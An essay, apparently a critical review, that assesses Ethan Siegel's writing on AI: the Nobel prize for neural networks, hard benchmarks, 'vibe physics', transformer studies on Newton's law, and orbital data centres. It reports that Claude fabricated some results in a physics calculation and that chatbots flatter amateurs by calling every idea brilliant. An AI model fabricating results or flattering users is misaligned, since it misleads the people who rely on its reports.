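The sum runs over every pair of nodes, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between nodes i and j. To store a picture, Hopfield made connections positive between nodes with the same value in that picture and negative between nodes with opposite values, which gives the picture a low energy. Siegel's example is a grid of 14 by 19 squares, or 266 nodes. Given a damaged copy of the picture, the network flips a node whenever doing so lowers the energy, and usually ends at the original. Siegel compares this to trying to remember a line of Rick James's "Super Freak", which came back to him only when he sang the verse.

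Hinton's version, the Boltzmann machine, adds hidden nodes that do not stand for any part of the picture. It produces each pattern with a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), the rule physicists use for the energies of atoms at temperature T. It can therefore generate new patterns that resemble its training data, while Hopfield's network can only retrieve stored ones. Siegel has a good case, since both men took working equations from statistical physics. He added that people had once dismissed biophysics and computational physics in the same way.

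He overstates the case in places. He calls both winners physicists, but Hinton trained in psychology and artificial intelligence. He also says everything in AI today relies on the prizewinning work, but current language models use neither Hopfield networks nor Boltzmann machines. They learn by backpropagation, a method that works backwards from an error to find how much each connection contributed to it. Hinton helped develop that too, but it is not a method from physics. Siegel wrongly describes it as part of a simplified Boltzmann machine.

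Siegel was enthusiastic about scientific uses of neural networks, such as mapping the Milky Way in neutrinos, processing the data for the first image of a black hole's edge, predicting the shapes of proteins and detecting breast cancer earlier. He was scornful of chatbots, which he said filled the internet with "confident declarations of dubious veracity". These opinions are consistent, because an astronomer who trains a network to find planets can test it on stars whose planets are already known, while most people who ask a chatbot a question have no such check.

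### Humanity's Last Exam

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote to Siegel that autumn. He said that OpenAI's o1 model was matching physics doctoral students on various tests, but that nobody knew whether such systems were close to expertise or only mimicking it. His centre and the company Scale AI were collecting extremely hard questions from specialists for a test called Humanity's Last Exam. Siegel shared this doubt about the models but thought the exam could not settle it.

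Siegel argued in *Why “humanity’s last exam” will ultimately fail humanity* that a program with enough memorised facts can do well on multiple-choice questions, and that its answers don't show whether it reasoned. He relied on Ananthaswamy, who had told him in July that these programs can beat people at narrow tasks but do not generalise to questions unlike their training data.

One of Siegel's examples needs only school arithmetic. What is the smallest integer whose square is between 15 and 26? The only squares in that range are 16 and 25, so four integers qualify:

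(−5)² = 25, (−4)² = 16, 4² = 16, 5² = 25

The smallest is −5. Siegel reported that almost all LLMs answered 4, then −4 when he told them to consider negative numbers, and reached −5 only after another hint. He also asked who roller-skated in Michael Jackson's video for "Bad". The skater was Roger Green, but one model's answer was the actor Wesley Snipes.

Siegel blamed both failures on training data that lacked a clear example of the right answer. That is a good explanation for the skater, because nobody can work out a stranger's name by thinking. But a model that has learned to list the candidates and compare them can solve the integer problem without having seen it before, so the lack of an example is a poor explanation for that failure.

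Siegel sent Hendrycks five questions of the kind he would put to a fellow astrophysicist. One asks when the Mészáros effect stops being a useful approximation, which is close to the subject of his own doctorate. For roughly the first 50,000 years, light and other radiation outweighed matter and made the universe expand so fast that clumps of dark matter hardly grew. In the simplest treatment, the density contrast δ follows

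δ ∝ 1 + (3/2) y

where y is the density of matter divided by the density of radiation. At the beginning y is almost 0. By the time the two densities are equal, y is 1 and the contrast has grown only two and a half times. The formula assumes that radiation is spread evenly, which fails for regions so large that light has not yet had time to cross them. It also ignores ordinary matter, which light kept from clumping.

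A good answer has to find these assumptions and judge which matters most. Siegel found that chatbots' answers to his five questions were partly right at best. But only a specialist can mark such answers, and marking thousands of them for every new model would be slow and expensive.

Phan and colleagues described the finished exam in January 2025 in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Fewer than a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest ask for a short exact answer. The organisers rejected questions that a quick web search could answer, and kept some of the exam's questions private to detect memorised answers. Siegel's description is therefore wrong for most of the exam, but his complaint that the examiners see only an answer, not the reasoning, applies to short answers too.

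The best model in that paper scored 8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported 74.2 per cent for its latest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some of the difference is because the newer model could use tools. Siegel had already written that passing the exam would not mean general intelligence had arrived, so the scores alone do not prove him wrong.

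Results on another test are more awkward for his argument. Siegel quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that memorization is enough to solve almost all current tests of AI. Chollet designs tests to prevent this. In the latest, ARC-AGI-3, a model must work out the rules and the goal of unfamiliar environments that resemble simple video games. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 per cent, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Astra scored 100 per cent with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models.

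In 2024 Siegel told readers that any question requiring reasoning rather than rote memory would reveal an LLM's limits. That fairly described many models then but is now out of date. He may still be right that no existing test can establish general intelligence.

### Vibe physics

In "vibe coding", people describe a program to a chatbot and let it write the code. By the summer of 2025, some people, including prominent technology entrepreneurs, said they were doing theoretical physics this way. Siegel replied in his Big Think column with *Why “vibe physics” is the ultimate example of AI slop*, which was online by 30 July 2025. He began by pointing out that physics must be quantitative and predict "how much" of an effect to expect.

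He argued that laypeople cannot check the physics a chatbot gives them, that the models of the time could not recover even Newton's law of gravity from data, and that the theories that come out of such conversations have no merit. The evidence for these claims varies a good deal.

Siegel's claim about laypeople is well supported. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins and four co-authors ran an experiment with models altered to favour fringe physics. Non-experts found it hard to detect that the answers were misleading. Because the models were altered, the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary chatbots mislead people, but it does suggest that people would not notice when it happened.

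Matt von Hippel, a physicist and science writer, explained the problem differently in August 2025, in 4gravitons' *Microdosing Vibe Physics*, which did not mention Siegel. In principle, he wrote, a computer could compare every possible theory with all the evidence, but this would take far too long. Physicists use hunches to decide which theories and evidence to look at, and their hunches are good because they have spent years on one kind of problem. They also reject most bad ideas within moments. Amateurs who do vibe physics supply the hunches themselves and leave the checking to the chatbot. Von Hippel thought this was backwards, because chatbots were good at hunches and "awful at checking things".

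One of his readers had spent six months on vibe physics with ChatGPT and Grok 3. The reader found that chatbots call every idea brilliant before evaluating it, and described the praise as addictive. The reader also recommended having one chatbot review another's papers, and was looking for a physicist mentor.

### Could the models find Newton's law?

Siegel's evidence about Newton's law came from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They started from a piece of history. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton then found the force behind the ellipses:

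F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. His law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a program that predicts orbits well has found something like Newton's law or only a pattern like Kepler's.

They simulated planets orbiting many suns, recorded the positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, to predict the next position. Its predictions were accurate, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. They then gave it a few examples of the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A model that had already learned Newton's law should be able to predict the remaining forces from so few examples.

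The transformer predicted them badly. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that would fit its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that differed for each sample of solar systems. In a broader test, they retrained the transformer on many small invented tasks and checked whether it treated two situations alike when the positions, speeds and masses were alike. It did this far less than a program using Newton's mechanics would.

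They also gave a version of the force problem to general-purpose models, including o3, Claude and Gemini, and these did not recover the law either. Any of them could have output Newton's law on request, but they had not identified it as the rule the numbers followed.

Siegel reported the failure correctly but misread the term "foundation model," taking it to mean an underlying law, such as Newton's. In the paper, a foundation model is an AI program trained on a large body of data and then adapted to new tasks. The underlying law is part of what Vafa and colleagues call a world model, an account of the situation that carries over from one task to another. The mistake does not change the result, but a reader of Siegel's essay could miss that the main experiment used a transformer trained only on orbits, not on physics books or any other text.

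The failure could also be fixed. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of it to the way Vafa and colleagues had entered the positions. Vafa's team had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals, each about two million kilometres wide, and given every interval its own label. The labels didn't show which intervals were close together, so the transformer had to learn this from the data, and it learned only a rough map. Without accurate distances, it could not learn a force that depends on distance.

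Liu and colleagues entered the positions as ordinary numbers instead, and added small random errors during training so that the transformer would learn to cope with its own mistakes. It then predicted orbits well, but by fitting ellipses to the whole path, as Kepler had. The last change was to let it see only the most recent positions. Under Newton's laws two are enough, if they are a short time Δt apart:

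next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + a (Δt)²

where a is the acceleration due to the Sun's gravity. With too little of the path to fit an ellipse, the transformer developed an internal representation of the force.

So Siegel was right about the models that Vafa and colleagues tested, but their result does not show that a transformer can't find a physical law. Liu and colleagues did have to help their transformer by choosing restrictions that suit Newton's mechanics, and they knew the answer they were looking for.

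### Physicists who work with chatbots

In the summer of 2025, many specialists would have agreed with Siegel that chatbots were poor theoretical physicists. In *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that the models were competent at mathematics and code but weak in physical intuition and unreliable in their reasoning. They argued that better prompts would not be enough, and that useful models would need special training and tools for checking their work.

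Counterexamples appeared within a year. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, directed Claude through a research calculation and described the work in Anthropic's *Vibe physics*. The calculation concerned a quantity that describes the shape of the debris from particle collisions. Physicists predict how often each value occurs by adding up a series of ever smaller corrections, but at one point, known as the Sudakov shoulder, the corrections stop getting smaller and the answer becomes nonsense. The remedy is to identify the most troublesome part of every correction and add those parts together. Physicists understood the principle, but nobody had carried out the full calculation for this case.

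Claude did the work but fabricated some results. Schwartz could catch this because he had picked a calculation he was "confident I could do myself". His experience therefore supports Siegel's point about laypeople but counts against his point about merit. Siegel also uses "vibe physics" to mean work by amateurs who cannot check the results, while Schwartz uses it for work he could check himself.

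Anthropic also used Claude on a problem that von Hippel himself had named, which he called serious and publishable. Von Hippel wrote on 4gravitons that he had not seen the logs of the work, but that the company's staff could answer detailed questions and that the result was in line with what he expected of its science software. The company had not needed an unreleased model for it. (Anthropic paid von Hippel to write about the work for its science blog, and it also published Schwartz's account, so neither is a disinterested source.)

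Readers then began sending von Hippel breakthroughs they claimed to have made with AI. He replied on 4gravitons that he was usually the wrong person to ask, and that their failure to realise this was "a bad sign". He had come to accept that a chatbot could help solve a real physics problem, but he remained as doubtful as Siegel about what amateurs sent him.

Experimental physicists have also found uses for AI. Sarah Demers of Yale told Quanta Magazine, for *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026), that AI lets her ask new questions of data from old experiments whose computer systems no longer exist, provided she asks carefully. In March 2026 Physics World reported Schwartz's view that AI will keep getting better at physics and "We will not". He thought it might learn to ask good questions within ten years. Some people in Siegel's own field worry more about AI's success than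 its mistakes, and many astrophysicists told Science in 2026 that they feared AI could end astrophysics as a human activity.

Siegel's claim that chatbot physics has no merit was a reasonable warning to the people writing to him, but by mid-2026 it was wrong as a general statement about physics done with chatbots.

### Data centres in space

Siegel probably also wrote a 2026 Big Think article about SpaceX's plan for a million satellites to serve as AI data centres. According to the article, engineers may solve the problems of launch costs, repairs and power, but cosmic rays and cooling are obstacles set by physics.

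Cosmic rays can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory. One such change can turn 5 into 37, since the two differ by a single binary digit. According to the article, the only way to detect such an error is to run two or three copies of the data centre. But ordinary servers already store a few extra digits with each block of data, which let them find and correct single errors.

The cooling argument is that a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away and can only radiate it, too slowly for a rack of AI computers using 60 kilowatts. The heat that a flat panel radiates from its two sides is

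P = 2 ε σ A T⁴

where A is the area of one side, T is the temperature above absolute zero, σ is a constant of nature and ε measures how well the surface radiates. For a good surface (ε = 0.9) at 27 °C, 60 kilowatts needs about 73 square metres, or somewhat more once sunlight and the Earth's warmth are included. The solar panels that the article proposes for the same rack cover about 256. Cooling a million such satellites might well cost too much, but the laws of physics do not forbid it.

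Siegel does not take a position in any of these essays on whether AI could cause a catastrophe or how governments should regulate it. The Center for AI Safety is best known for warning about that danger, but he objected only to its exam. He worries that people will trust answers they cannot check. On AI's broader consequences, he wrote in the Nobel essay that the next steps are "up to us".
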